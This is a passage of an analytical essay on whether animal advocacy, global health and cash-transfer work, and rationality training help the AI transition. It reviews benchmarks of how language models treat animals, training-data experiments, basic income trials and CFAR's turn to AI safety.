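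Some readers thought the new fields were not ready for more people. One pointed out that they have few mentors and little feedback, so newcomers could easily do nothing useful or steer a field in a bad direction. MacAskill had made a similar point about the fields' capacity, and expected most people to follow other careers for now and perhaps switch later. Another reader doubted that most of the list would matter once superintelligence exists, because people would no longer be in control, whether the outcome was good or bad. On that view, work on democracy or persuasion is useful mainly if it makes a friendly superintelligence more likely.

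Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher, raised a more basic doubt in the comments on *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*. He suggested that some of these problems may be impossible to solve in time without pausing AI for decades. Answering questions about the welfare of AI systems, for example, may require understanding consciousness. A new movement would also give people jobs and status that depended on having answers, which might lead them to resist a pause.

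MacAskill replied that partial progress counts, and that a short delay might bring much of the benefit of a long one. If each doubling of the available time is worth the same, going from six months to a year helps as much as going from ten years to twenty. Dai answered that the early years of a pause can be worth less than later ones if several problems all have to be solved. In an example based on Dai's formula, the chance of failing at any one problem starts at 50% and halves every ten years. With four such problems, the chance of solving them all is about 6% at the start, 32% after ten years and 59% after twenty, so the second decade adds slightly more than the first. In April 2026, Michael Dickens added that MacAskill favours a pause once AI reaches human level, so preparing for one should rank at least alongside the causes MacAskill had listed.

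Nick Laing objected on behalf of people already doing useful work. He argued that skills and organisations take years to build, and that a movement that hurries experienced people on to the next cause may waste what they have built. MacAskill agreed that the movement had achieved a lot, but said its purpose was to do the most good, and that choosing the wrong priorities would lose a meaningful share of the possible impact.

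A reader also suspected motivated reasoning in the proposal itself. MacAskill argued for it partly because the movement had lost its intellectual energy, and he called it "a very fortunate bonus" that the new causes raised so many unanswered questions. The reader thought he should have started from what would do the most good, not from the movement's troubles, and added that people drawn to effective altruism tend to overrate speculative philosophy because they enjoy it. The proposal also fits Lewis's pattern, since MacAskill is a philosopher and a founder of the movement. But his main argument is that these problems are large and almost nobody works on them, which anyone can check whether or not they care about reviving the movement.

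## Is work for animals today also a way to make AI go well?

Animal advocates who say their work helps AI go well usually rely on a chain of causes. Campaigns change public attitudes, laws and what people write. Developers train AI systems on that writing, and a society that cares more about animals gives those systems different instructions. The systems then run farms, design food and perhaps decide whether to bring wildlife to other planets, so their values determine what happens to animals. Those values may also determine what happens to digital minds, meaning AI systems that can suffer or enjoy their lives, if any ever exist.

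If the whole chain holds, a campaign against battery cages does some good for the AI transition, at least by the standards of people who count animals when judging it. For the campaign to be a priority on these grounds, it would also have to be more effective than direct ways of influencing AI, such as writing training data or persuading a developer to change its rules. Even if the values of AI systems matter enormously for animals, existing campaigns may not be a good way to change those values.

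### The argument before 2023

The idea predates the current interest in AI. In *Values spreading is often more important than extinction risk*, Tomasik (2013) considered someone with an unusual moral view. To that person, the future is worth roughly the chance that humanity survives and spreads into space, multiplied by the share of influence that people with the same view will have. The person can therefore do the most good by raising whichever factor can grow by the larger percentage. Almost everybody already wants humanity to survive, and Tomasik thought a multi-million-dollar organisation would be lucky to lower the risk of extinction by 0.1%. The same organisation might enlarge a tiny movement by 1% or more, which would do about ten times as much good by that movement's standards.

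The numbers were guesses, and Tomasik's example was about people who want to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. But the same arithmetic applies to any minority view, and by 2014 some donors were supporting animal charities partly for this reason. In 2018 Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, argued that persuading people to give moral weight to more kinds of beings, known as moral circle expansion, should take priority over AI alignment work aimed at preventing extinction. The hope is that a society that has learned to take a chicken's suffering seriously will find it easier to do the same for a digital mind.

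Organised work on AI and animals began around 2023, with a conference and a new group called AI for Animals, now Sentient Futures. By 2025 the group's largest conference had drawn more than 300 people, though perhaps only a dozen worked on the subject as any part of a full-time job.

These dates show that advocates did not invent the argument to please today's funders. But the argument could still be biased, since Lewis's 2016 examples already included animal advocates who had shifted their focus to the far future and still favored the same charities.

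Tomasik has also partly withdrawn the 2013 essay. He came to think that groups with different values do better by compromising than by each pushing its own values, because competing wastes resources they could spend on shared projects. The same worry applies to AI companies, since if animal advocates press a developer to train models on their views, the meat industry can do so too, with more money.

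### How AI models treat animals now

Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, showed 17 language models 1,003 everyday remarks that treat animals as things to use, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models labelled 86% of the remarks speciesist, meaning that they discriminate by species, but only 34% morally wrong. They labelled remarks about using animals for fur wrong most often (49%) and remarks about using them for meat least often (28%), which roughly matches Western custom. Newer and more capable models were no more likely to label the remarks wrong. These results give the advocates' argument some support, because we would expect them if models pick up the attitudes of the societies whose writing they learn from.

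Other tests assess the quality of a model's reasoning. Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0*, since renamed ANIMA, has 26 questions and scores the answers on 13 criteria, such as whether an answer acknowledges evidence that an animal feels pain. Some questions check that the model does not extend concern to things that cannot suffer. *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?* (Luong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds several rounds in which the user argues back, to see whether the model keeps its position.

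How well a model answers ethics questions may not predict much about how it acts when it has a task to finish. Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, had ten models book outings for customers who never mentioned animal welfare. In Seville, the options included a bullfight, a flamenco show and a tour of the cathedral. An agent choosing at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided it 64.7% of the time, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 avoided it 19% of the time.

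The comparison with chance may make the models look more callous than they are. The researchers made the harmful outing the closest match to each request, so a human travel agent might well have booked it too. The models' scores also rose by 17 to 77 percentage points when the instructions described the company as one that favours trips that are good for people, animals and places.

Instructions mattered even more in a farming game. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) put each of nine models in charge of two tractors harvesting corn. When an animal stood in the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go round it, which usually took two units of fuel. The tractors had plenty to spare. One version of the instructions listed "morality" as part of the crew's score, without defining the word. With that version, five of the six reasoning models in the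 comparison drove over fewer than 6% of the animals they met. Without it, all six drove over more than 84%, and GPT-5.6 Terra went from 0.4% to 100%.

The models almost always avoided rocks, which damage the tractor, so they understood the controls. But concern for animals does not fully explain the result, since mentioning morality also led GPT-5.6 Sol to spare nearly every hay bale. The effect was also fragile. Four lines about how the tractor works, with no mention of animals, raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 3% to 18% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 4% to 39%. Filler text of the same length had no such effect.

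Results from one test do not carry over reliably to another. Of the four models given both the travel test and the farming test, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on travel and worst on farming. In writing tasks, Jotautaitė and colleagues found that models often excused harm to farmed animals but refused to excuse harm to other animals. On the virtual farm, however, all nine models ran over wild animals more often than farm animals, perhaps because farm animals are somebody's property. An advocate who hopes to make models "care about animals" therefore has to specify the situations in which they should do so.

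In both the travel and farming tests, a few words from whoever deployed the model changed its behaviour greatly. That supports the part of the chain about what AI systems are told to do. It also suggests that the relevant audience is fairly small, consisting of the developers and businesses that write the instructions. A campaign aimed at supermarkets or the general public reaches them only indirectly.

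### From campaigns to training data

The best-known attempt to change a model's values through its training text used documents that researchers made for the purpose. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, generated about 2,500 documents, many in the style of institutional reports, that linked helpful and honest AI systems with empathy for non-human beings. After training on these documents, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 77% on ANIMA, compared with 40% for a version trained on questions with animal-friendly answers.

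The two versions did not get equal amounts of material. The documents supplied about 27 times as much relevant text, so their format may not explain the gap. The advantage also faded as the researchers gave both versions ordinary training in following instructions. After 2,500 ordinary examples the scores were 48% and 42%, and after 5,000 they were about 52% each. Commercial developers use far more ordinary training than that. (They could also use far more animal documents, and other researchers have found that effects of this kind can survive later training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the order of the training steps explains the difference.)

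A model trained on the animal documents showed more compassion towards people than one trained on documents about urban density, and the difference persisted after ordinary training. This result matters to people who care mainly about humans because it is the most direct evidence that work for animals could make AI better for everyone. However, it comes from a single small model and 15 questions, and the documents were full of general phrases such as "sentient beings", which cover humans too.

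Direct training can also be fairly precise. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained a model to give weight to animal suffering whenever animals were relevant, and it still answered programming questions normally.

None of this text came from a campaign, but Brazilek and Dunn (2026) came closer in *Assert, don't describe* by imitating how advocates write. They trained two small models on sets of 100 short passages that differed in one feature of style, then checked which of two prepared answers each model gave a higher probability. Moral vocabulary, confident claims and descriptions of severe harm strengthened the preference for the animal-friendly answer, while hedging and concrete physical detail weakened it. Reports from undercover investigations often combine descriptions of severe injuries with concrete physical detail, so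 their net effect is hard to guess.

Before this training, both models favoured the animal-friendly answer on 48 of the 50 items. Afterwards, that preference was weaker in most versions of the smaller model. More writing about animals can therefore weaken a model's preference for animal-friendly answers. Brazilek and Dunn recommend taking a clear position in text that may end up in training data. Following this advice would redirect an organisation's work slightly, since it would at least have to change how it writes.

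They also mention earlier work in which advocates' edits to Wikipedia changed what models predicted. But they think the method behind such results cannot show whether a model's stance changed or the model became more familiar with the vocabulary.

The travel test is the only evidence here about real public debate. Across its 13 scenarios, models avoided an activity more often when a larger share of the public discussion about it concerned animal welfare, with a rank correlation of 0.58. They avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1%. The total amount of criticism was much more weakly correlated with avoidance, at 0.30, which could easily be due to chance.

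Thirteen scenarios is a small sample, and news coverage alone had a correlation of only 0.10. Widespread dislike of an activity could also produce both the criticism and the models' reluctance. If the share of discussion is what matters, campaigns about meat have poor prospects, because recipes and restaurant reviews will outnumber criticism of chicken farming for a long time.

Most of these experiments involve Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a group that exists to make AI systems more compassionate and therefore wants the approach to work. But it has published results that weaken its case, including the fading advantage, and it scored both the travel and the farming tests by fixed rules, so a sympathetic judge could not affect the scores.

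### Would animal-friendly values decide anything?

Even if advocates can change today's models, the models that matter most for animals do not exist yet. Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West (2025), in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, give two reasons why changes might carry over to later models. Developers may keep using the same written principles and tests, and today's models help produce the training data for later ones. But a developer might switch to entirely different methods, or undo a change that annoys customers, such as making a model refuse to explain how to cook veal.

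They also doubt that values will matter as much as advocates assume. A farmer who cares about animals still has trouble competing with cheaper and crueller farms, and AI systems that run businesses could face the same pressure. The values of any single system could also matter less because many systems may share control, or humans may keep making the important decisions.

Some well-meant values could do harm. Farmed animals may disappear because something cheaper replaces them, as tractors replaced oxen. An AI system with fixed beliefs about how to treat hens properly might keep farming them when it could have stopped. Vaintrob and West therefore prefer to encourage general values. They also expect that most animals in a transformed world would be wild ones that people preserve because they are attached to nature. They think it is probably good for future AI systems to be friendlier to animals,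 but less clearly good than one might expect.

If digital minds come to outnumber animals, a general habit of taking unfamiliar minds seriously could be very valuable, which strengthens the case for animal work. But the case is weakened because a rule about cages would do nothing for digital minds, so the benefit depends on concern spreading from one kind of being to another. The result on compassion towards humans is weak evidence that concern can spread this way within a model, but it does not show that a voter who supports cage-free eggs will one day support rights for software.

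### What advocates should do differently

In *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, Harris (2025) calls business as usual "quite clearly the wrong answer" for people who accept that transformative AI (AI that drastically changes the economy and society) may come soon. Harris makes exceptions for people who have weighed the evidence and expect slower progress, and for organisations unusually well placed to help if progress is slow.

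Advocates who think nobody can foresee or influence what happens after AI arrives should look for faster results, such as helping shrimp farmers adopt more humane slaughter. That would rule out many existing corporate campaigns, which take three to five years to make a difference. Harris is least optimistic about this option, partly because it makes factory farming less likely to have ended by the time AI arrives.

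The other options mostly involve new activities, so they don't justify a charity keeping its current programme and changing only how it describes it. Advocates could fight bans on cultivated meat, which is grown from cells, or build up skills and financial reserves. They could try to influence the values of AI systems and the people who control them. They could also move into AI welfare or general AI safety, as Harris has largely done after years of paid work on farmed animals.

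Vaintrob and West recommend keeping much more of the old work, though Anima International, the charity with a team on AI values, had asked West for the advice. They concluded that radical changes were not yet warranted. Neither was working on animal welfare at the time, and they spent only two or three days on the review. Their main advice is to count almost none of the effects a campaign would have after AI has transformed the world, unless there is a specific reason to expect them to last. For example, a McDonald's pledge to use cage-free eggs may no longer matter once the economy has changed beyond recognition.

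One estimate for Anima's work in Poland assumed that such pledges would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. An alternative estimate that allows for AI cut this to nine years. Even a flat discount of 10% a year would make a large difference to slow projects. If AI has a 10% chance each year of making a reform irrelevant, a reform that takes five years to come into force has a 59% chance of still mattering by then.

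Lewis Bollard, who makes grants for farm animal welfare, thought that valuing the later effects at roughly zero went too far. He described six possible outcomes by 2050, and in three of them the pledge is irrelevant, for example because everyone eats cultivated meat. In the other three it could survive, because McDonald's outlasts even radical change, AI turns out to be more like the internet, or AGI never arrives. West replied that companies already use a rise of about 40% in egg prices as an excuse to drop their pledges. A restaurant chain that no longer needs human workers would probably also find something more profitable, and possibly crueller, than battery cages.

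Vaintrob and West recommend some new work, including research on wild animals and a search for laws that could keep factory farming going after it has lost its purpose. But they justify conventional campaigns by their benefits to animals in the next decade or so. They do not say that cage-free campaigns help AI go well, so their advice avoids suspicious convergence even though it leaves many activities unchanged.

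Some advocates go further than either position and argue that factory farming and transformative AI will not coexist. In their view, either AI progress slows down and ordinary advocacy still makes sense, or superintelligence changes everything. An AI that can build self-copying machines could easily produce meat more cheaply than a farm. It would also be a better campaigner and lawyer than any human, so training staff to use today's AI tools, or preparing them for future fights over meat regulation, would not stay useful for long. These advocates favour research on whether aligned AI would treat animals well, and some also favour campaigning for a pause in AI development. Both are new to most animal groups, although corporate campaigners' skills would transfer well to a pause campaign.

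The prediction may be too confident, since laws and habits can outlive the reasons for them, and Bollard's middle outcomes are not absurd. Its practical consequences are also less drastic than they sound. If a transformed world is too strange to plan for, advocates can do the most good in worlds that AI changes less, where the old campaigns are still useful. As with the shallow review, the reason to continue them is that they help animals soon.

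### Campaigns compared with direct work

Advocates who claim that ordinary campaigns are among the best ways to influence AI need to compare those campaigns with other ways of influencing it, not just show that AI values matter. Suppose a direct project has a 10% chance of changing how future AI systems treat animals, and a cage-free campaign of the same cost has a 1% chance. If AI values last and matter, the change would do 10,000 units of good. The campaign also does 100 units of good for hens now.

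| Chance that AI values last and matter | Direct project | Campaign: through AI | Campaign: for hens now | Campaign: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| 5% | 50 | 5 | 100 | 105 |

With these invented numbers, the direct project is better if the chance that AI values last and matter is above about 11%, and the campaign is better below that. At 5%, about 95% of the campaign's value comes from the hens. Doubts about the future reduce both AI benefits by the same proportion, so they can't make the campaign the better way to influence AI. To show that it is the better way, an advocate has to argue that the 1% is too low.

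Some evidence suggests that direct work can succeed. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on the leaderboard described in Faunalytics' *CompassionBench*, although the previous version, Opus 4.5, had come last. The test's makers credit an instruction about harm to animals in Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company's models should behave. The two models differ in other ways too, so the instruction may not be the cause. Advocates can also work through regulators. Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists risks to non-human welfare, though it does not require any particular test for them.

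The best support for ordinary campaigns is in a footnote to the shallow review. Vaintrob very tentatively suggests that treating animals better as soon as possible might be about as likely to make future AI systems animal-friendly as targeted changes to current training methods. If so, the campaign in the example would have the same 10% chance as the direct project and would also help the hens, making it the better choice. But the footnote says the two writers had barely thought about the idea, and the suggestion reflects low expectations of the targeted changes as much as high hopes for the campaigns.

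Researchers could test part of the claim that animal advocacy also helps AI go well by training one model on the news coverage and public debate that a real campaign produced, and another on documents written to train AI that cost as much as the campaign. Experiments so far have used text that researchers wrote or generated themselves, so they are better evidence that writing training documents helps than that campaigning does.

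## Does health and anti-poverty work help the AI transition?

Advocates for the global poor give three arguments that their work is relevant to AI. Healthier and richer societies might cope better with the upheaval from AI. Cash-transfer programmes, which give people money without conditions, might show governments how to support workers whom AI replaces. And if the poorest people gain nothing from AI, it is hard to say that the transition went well. The first argument is the oldest, and Lewis admitted that he had once used a similar one.

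### Healthier and richer societies

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early version of the argument in *Flow-through effects*, a 2013 post on GiveWell's blog. He noted that life has improved on nearly every measure since the Industrial Revolution, and inferred that people who escape disease and poverty tend to go on to help others. The indirect benefits of a bed net that protects against malaria might therefore exceed the direct ones. He thought it conceivable that someone who cared only about women's education should pay for bed nets.

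Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, doubted this in the comments. He thought that even a random selection of projects aimed at a narrow problem, such as tracking asteroids, would probably help with it more than bed nets would. But he found it more plausible that bed nets would help with a goal as broad as making the future go better. By this reasoning, bed nets can do almost nothing for the technical problem of controlling AI systems, but it is more plausible that they help societies adjust to those systems.

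Toby Ord objected that wealth and well-being can go together without one causing the other, and that even real indirect effects could be tiny beside the direct ones. He also called attempts to speed up growth the main failure in the history of aid, whereas health aid had succeeded hugely. (Karnofsky thought the record on growth was inconclusive, because countries with more obstacles to growth attract more aid.)

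Karnofsky defended his view with an example. Project X has a 10% chance of saving a thousand people, and project Y has a 0.1% chance of saving a million. Counting only direct effects, Y is ten times better, at 1,000 expected lives to 100. But suppose that one in a hundred of the people saved tries to solve whichever problem remains, with the same odds of success as the donor. If X succeeds, ten of the people it saves will take on Y, and together they have about a 1% chance of saving the million. Karnofsky concluded that X was about ten times better than Y. He overlooked the 90% chance that X fails. Once we include it, X is worth about 1,100 lives and Y about 1,000, so the indirect effects make the two projects about equally good.

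Beckstead replied that the example depends on one problem being vastly bigger than the other. He later conceded that it might apply where success is all-or-nothing and would change the world. Preventing an AI catastrophe could be such a case, but the people saved would also need to be as likely as the donor to solve the problem. Bed nets mostly save small children, who will still be at school in ten years. Those children and their descendants had time to contribute when the argument was about the distant future, but a deadline of a decade or two removes most of that time.

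In *Empowerment and Catastrophic Risk* (2013), Karnofsky argued that faster development probably makes the world safer even when it creates new dangers, because it shortens the wait between a danger and its remedy. He made an exception for risks that people identify before the technology exists, if they also have a promising plan that needs time. He knew of no compelling example then, but many people who want to slow AI down would now say that AI is one. That is hardly a reason to oppose growth in very poor countries, since such growth does little to speed up AI, but for the same reason it also does little to help anyone control AI.

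A recent essay, *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?*, suggests that a "healthier, wealthier, more unified world" might survive an AI crisis that would otherwise cause a collapse. The essay calls the link from prosperity to international cooperation speculative and does not estimate the size of the effect. The limited evidence on politics is discouraging. OpenResearch, a non-profit lab founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave low-income Americans an extra $12,000 a year. According to its *Key Findings* on political attitudes, the money had little effect on most political outcomes. Larger gains in much poorer countries might have more effect.

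Health and anti-poverty work probably helps the AI transition somewhat, and it would help more if the transition took several decades. That doesn't make it a priority, since the same money might do more if donors spent it directly on AI. Another post on the GiveWell blog came close to claiming that it is one. The post said that even people who give overwhelming weight to the far future have good reason to consider GiveWell's top charities, partly for their flow-through effects. The argument supports considering those charities but not prioritizing them.

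### What cash transfers can teach

Governments want advice on supporting people whose jobs disappear. Fortune (2026) reported that the British investment minister, Jason Stockwood, said his government was weighing a universal basic income, meaning regular payments to everyone, to support workers in industries that AI threatens. Altman had the same worry in 2016, when he wrote that technology might eliminate traditional jobs and make a basic income necessary, according to CBS News. OpenResearch's trial grew out of that concern, so nobody added AI to its purpose later to attract money.

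The trial ran from 2020 to 2023 in Illinois and Texas. Two non-profits paid $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 randomly chosen people, and $50 a month to a control group of 2,000. Participants were 21 to 40 years old and had an average household income of about $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by about 40%. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues report the results in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024, revised 2025).

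People who received the larger payment worked one to two hours a week less than the control group, and their partners cut back by about as much. The share of recipients in the labour market was 3.9 percentage points lower. For each dollar of the transfer, households earned about 29 cents less from other sources. Recipients used the extra time mainly for leisure. They did not find better jobs, and the researchers could rule out even small improvements in job quality. They showed more interest in starting businesses but did not start noticeably more of them. Their well-being rose in the first year and then fell back to the level of the control group.

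How much the fall in work matters depends on what AI does to jobs. While employers still need workers, people who work less produce less and pay less tax. If AI has already taken the jobs, a lost hour or two of work hardly matters, and it is more worrying that the gain in well-being was short-lived.

The trial also tested something different from job loss. At the start, 58% of the participants had jobs and 32% had a disability, according to a summary by the US Administration for Children and Families. The money came on top of whatever they earned. An office worker who lost a $60,000 salary to AI and received $12,000 a year would still lose 80% of that income. The trial paid too few people to show how government payments to everyone would affect prices, wages or politics.

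Results from extreme poverty are even harder to apply to the AI transition. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people, is paying up to 230,000 adults in Malawi about $700 each, roughly a year's economic output per person. *The World's Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy* (Knight, 2026) describes a village where recipients bought sewing machines, goats and the area's first refrigerator. The economist Dennis Egger, who has studied GiveDirectly's programmes, finds that each dollar generates about $2.50 of local economic activity over 30 months and that child mortality falls. A laid-off accountant in Ohio already has basic appliances and probably needs a new occupation more than equipment for a small business.

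Asterisk magazine, GiveDirectly and the Swiss science network Swissnex held a panel on these questions in October 2025. Nick Allardice, who runs GiveDirectly, said that in its Kenyan trial, people who received about $500 as a lump sum did better on practically every measure than those who received a similar amount in monthly instalments. He thought this was because they invested the money. The journalist Kelsey Piper wondered whether American trials had disappointed because nobody had tried comparably large lump sums, perhaps $100,000 per person. Caitlin Tulloch, a research director at GiveDirectly, expected the effects to be weaker even then. She said that in a country with more opportunities, the people who can escape poverty most easily have often done so already, and those who are still poor tend to have several problems that cash alone may not solve.

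Saffron Huang, who studies AI's effects on society at Anthropic, argued against cash payments, partly to liven up the discussion. She thought technology executives were taking a policy that works in poor countries and applying it where the evidence is weaker. She also said that payments would leave the ownership of AI in a few hands, and that people the economy no longer needed would have little power to stop a government from cutting the payments. Piper had the same fear, having watched the United States dismantle its foreign aid agency that spring. A trial of a few thousand people can't settle this, because the risk comes from the politics of a whole country living on transfers.

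The closest thing to a direct test is the AI Dividend, which began paying $1,000 a month for a year to people who had lost work or pay to AI. BIEN (2026), a network that studies basic income, relayed a report that the programme had $300,000 to start with and would cover 25 to 50 people. Even if the organisers compared 50 recipients with 50 similar people who got nothing, chance alone could easily produce a difference in employment of 15 percentage points, compared with the 3.9-point effect in OpenResearch's much larger trial.

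Cash programmes therefore offer some lessons for the AI transition, such as how to deliver payments and whether to pay them all at once. But these lessons come from trials, and another thousand transfers in Malawi would add little to them. A donor who took this argument seriously would fund a large trial among displaced workers in rich countries, which would divert money from the people GiveDirectly exists to help. Such a trial might be a good way to help the transition, though donors would still need to weigh it against research on other policies, including wider ownership of AI companies.

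Linking the two causes also has drawbacks for people who support basic income. The Daily Economy's *What 122 Universal Basic Income Experiments Actually Show*, a hostile review, calls AI the "latest excuse" for an old idea. Oshan Jarow, a more sympathetic writer at Vox, makes a related point in a passage quoted in The Week's *Big Tech's answer for AI-driven job loss*. If mass unemployment does not arrive, support based on that prediction may vanish, so campaigners might do better to argue that cash reduces poverty.

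### If the poorest gain nothing

Allardice said at the panel that he did not care very much about preparing rich countries for automation, compared with the 800 million people in extreme poverty whom the new wealth might not reach. He did not claim that giving cash to poor villagers would help rich countries prepare. His case for GiveDirectly's work depends on how much poor people need the money, so the work does not also have to help the AI transition.

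His worry raises the question of what it means for AI to go well. GiveDirectly's *The robots work at night* (2026) notes that most major AI companies promise to benefit all of humanity, and treats the poorest communities as one of the clearest tests of that promise. For a donor who accepts this standard, work that helps poor people share in the gains helps the AI transition. But a clinic that treats parasites this year has no obvious effect on who later receives the wealth AI creates. If every benefit to poor people during the transition counted as helping it, the claim would be true of any charity that helps poor people, and would give donors no reason to choose one over another.

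Tulloch's example of the Green Revolution shows how a major technical advance can miss the people who need it most. From the 1960s, new crop varieties greatly increased harvests in Mexico and South Asia, but much of Africa gained far less. She said this was because Africa's soils and local climates vary so much that a variety bred for one place often did poorly in another, and because funders stopped paying for the research that might have adapted the crops.

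Some funders are now looking for work that would prevent a repeat. Deena Mousa, a programme officer at Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker that also supports GiveWell's recommended charities, has invited proposals for health and economic projects that respond to AI. In one scenario she describes, AI finds cures faster than poor countries can test, approve and distribute them, so the capacity to run trials and regulate medicines becomes the main constraint. In another, automation brings factories back to rich countries and takes over the remote work that poorer countries sell, removing a way that other countries have escaped poverty. She particularly wants new organisations and people new to the area. This is redirection, and the test of success is still how much people's health and incomes improve.

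This argument comes closest of the three to supporting a claim of priority. Someone who expects AI to remain under control and create enormous wealth could reasonably think that distributing that wealth is among the most important problems left. Columbia Business School's *Ending extreme poverty may cost less than you think* reports research estimating that cash transfers worth 0.3% of the world's output could cut extreme poverty to about 1%. If AI makes the world much richer, paying for this will be easier, and the hard part will be persuading whoever controls the wealth to do it. Existing health and cash programmes were not designed to do that, so the importance of distribution does not make them priorities.

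### A chatbot in Rwanda

GiveDirectly has also tested whether AI can help poor people directly. In rural Rwanda, it offered a WhatsApp chatbot based on ChatGPT to people who received its usual transfer of about $1,000. Recipients could ask it almost anything, and they asked about planning a business, a child who coughed at night, and quarrels with a spouse. Many used it late in the evening, when offices and clinics had closed.

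GiveDirectly says in its summary on the Effective Altruism Forum that it offered the chatbot to 832 people, but its longer report gives 832 as the number of people who sent the 21,169 messages and other inputs recorded between November 2025 and April 2026. Both can be right only if everyone who was offered the chatbot used it, so the figures do not show how popular it was. The longer report's figures average about 25 inputs per user over six months, and some of those inputs were menu taps.

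The chatbot often handled Kinyarwanda, the local language, poorly. Voice messages were slow and unreliable, a problem for people who cannot read well, and the model had much more information about the capital than about the villages. GiveDirectly has not yet measured whether the chatbot made anyone healthier or richer. It plans to compare cash alone with cash plus the chatbot, and says it will not expand the project unless the results are meaningfully better.

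If that trial succeeds, it will show that AI helps the poor, but not that work for the poor helps the AI transition. The pilot does help the transition slightly by showing developers where their models fail poor users. That benefit comes from the chatbot project and is not evidence of the value of the cash transfers that went with it.

### Bed nets need no AI argument

Many health programmes are worth funding regardless of how they affect the AI transition. A bed net hung at the end of 2026 will last about three years, until around the end of 2029. If AI has a 10% chance each year of making nets pointless, perhaps by helping to eradicate malaria, the net will still provide, on average, about 86% of the protection it would have provided otherwise. At 30% a year, the figure is about 61%.

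A bed net prevents a death quickly, but most of the years of life it saves come later, so their expected value depends on AI. The risk of an AI catastrophe lowers that value somewhat, and the chance that AI makes lives longer and richer raises it. Slower health projects depend more on how AI develops. For example, people planning a new medical school whose first doctors will qualify in eight years need to estimate what AI will be able to do by then.

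Bed nets bring a quick, local benefit, which makes them a safe choice even if AI soon transforms the world but also gives them little influence over how that transformation goes. A charity can therefore ask for bed net money from anyone who wants fewer children to die of malaria, including people who expect the transformation soon. It has much less to offer a donor who cares only about how the transformation goes.

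## Does teaching better reasoning or improving government help the AI transition?

Governments, companies and researchers will make thousands of decisions about AI during the transition, and clearer thinkers in better-run institutions should get more of them right. Teaching reasoning or reforming government is therefore more directly linked to AI than distributing bed nets is. But clearer thinking would improve almost any decision, so the same argument would show that teaching it helps almost any cause.

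The best-documented case is an organisation that publicly adopted this argument, changed much of its work to fit, and dropped it nine years later.

### A school of reasoning chooses AI

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), in California, has run workshops since 2012 that teach people to notice their biases, plan better and disagree productively. In its first eight years, it charged $3,900 for a residential workshop of four or five days. It presented itself as largely neutral between causes, so participants could apply the lessons to homelessness, a start-up or anything else.

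In December 2016, CFAR’s co-founder Anna Salamon announced that the organization would focus on AI safety. Salamon (2016) explained in *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* that making advanced AI safe is an unsolved research problem, so persuading more people to endorse AI safety would not solve it. "Nobody, today, has copyable opinions that will get us there," she wrote. She thought the main obstacle was "collective epistemology", meaning how well people form accurate beliefs together. CFAR would therefore teach general thinking skills to the fairly small groups most likely to matter: AI researchers and students, effective altruists choosing careers, and enthusiasts who wanted to understand how good thinking works.

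She thought these people could improve humanity's chances of survival the most per dollar CFAR spent, and added that this was partly specific to CFAR. The claim in the announcement was therefore about the best use of an existing school, which is weaker than saying that a donor worried about AI should fund a school of reasoning first.

Simple arithmetic shows why the argument is attractive. Suppose a field's progress equals the number of researchers multiplied by how well they think. In a field of 100 people, making everyone 10% better is worth as much as hiring ten more. Workshops for all 100 would have cost $390,000, while ten researchers at $100,000 each would cost $1 million a year. The workshops would pay for themselves within a year if they made people about 4% better, or about 6% after allowing for five lost working days.

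That is a low standard, but nobody had shown that the workshops met it. In a comment on a follow-up post from CFAR, a reader told a story about Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who helped discover the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their projects will take. Kahneman once led a team preparing teaching material on judgement, and its members expected to finish in about two years. When he asked the team's curriculum expert about similar projects, he learned that about 40% had never been finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. Another reader pointed out that knowing about a bias could make people less prone to it without making them immune. A third thought that if CFAR could reliably reduce the planning fallacy, it could make a fortune teaching software companies.

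### What changed at the workshops

At first, much of the change was in the description. Salamon told a worried reader that the general workshops would continue, with less direct focus but probably about as much development work. Her reasons were that an independent community of people interested in reasoning was valuable and that CFAR still needed the fees.

CFAR had begun this redirection before the announcement. In 2015, it ran a summer programme that recruited researchers for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. In 2018, the two organisations added workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, split about evenly between reasoning and the technical problem of AI alignment. According to CFAR's progress report (2019), these workshops took up about a third of its staff time. Together with the summer programme, they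 made up about half of its workshop output in 2018 and 2019. The total number of workshop days stayed roughly constant, so the AI programmes replaced other workshops.

According to the report, twelve graduates of the new workshops had also taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, and CFAR thought the workshops had helped cause nine of these moves. The report also found that 38 of 66 alignment researchers at five leading organisations had attended some CFAR workshop, and that workshops had played a real part in at least 15 of their careers. CFAR admitted that neither it nor the participants could say with much confidence what would have happened without the workshops. The figure of 38 is particularly hard to interpret, because MIRI used some of the workshops to find and assess people it might hire.

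These results are evidence that recruitment succeeded. But Salamon had argued that AI safety needed better thinking more than extra people, and the report did not measure whether anyone's thinking had improved. Its author guessed that about half of CFAR's impact came from benefits other than career changes, including better reasoning.

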